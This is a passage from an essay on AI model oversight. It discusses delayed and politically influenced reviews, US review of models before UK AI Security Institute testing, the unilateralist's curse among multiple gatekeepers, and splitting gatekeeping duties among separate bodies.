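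Fable got a quick review because its maker was worth nearly a trillion dollars and could negotiate with a cabinet secretary. A university laboratory that loses access to a model has no such influence, so a review needs to happen on a fixed date and not only when somebody powerful complains.

### More than one gatekeeper

Having several gatekeepers makes capture harder only if their interests differ. The officials who review AI models under the August rules all serve one president. Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch, answers to a different government. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute tested them, because the developers were American companies. This order does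 no harm if the British tests still follow promptly, but if American officials can use their review to block those tests, the public loses one of the few examiners with no stake in the American government's decisions.

Adding gatekeepers also changes how often they make mistakes. If all of them must approve a release, the most cautious one decides, as Diggans found, but if one approval is enough, the most permissive one does. If five independent gatekeepers each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving something dangerous, the chance that at least one does is again about 41%. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

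Gatekeeping can be divided so that one body writes the criteria, another applies them, and a third hears appeals and publishes figures on refusals. None of them then duplicates another's decision, and a government or company that wanted to misuse the system would have to influence more than one of them. This takes more time and staff, which is easier to justify for a national system of controls than for a journal deciding whether to print one paragraph.
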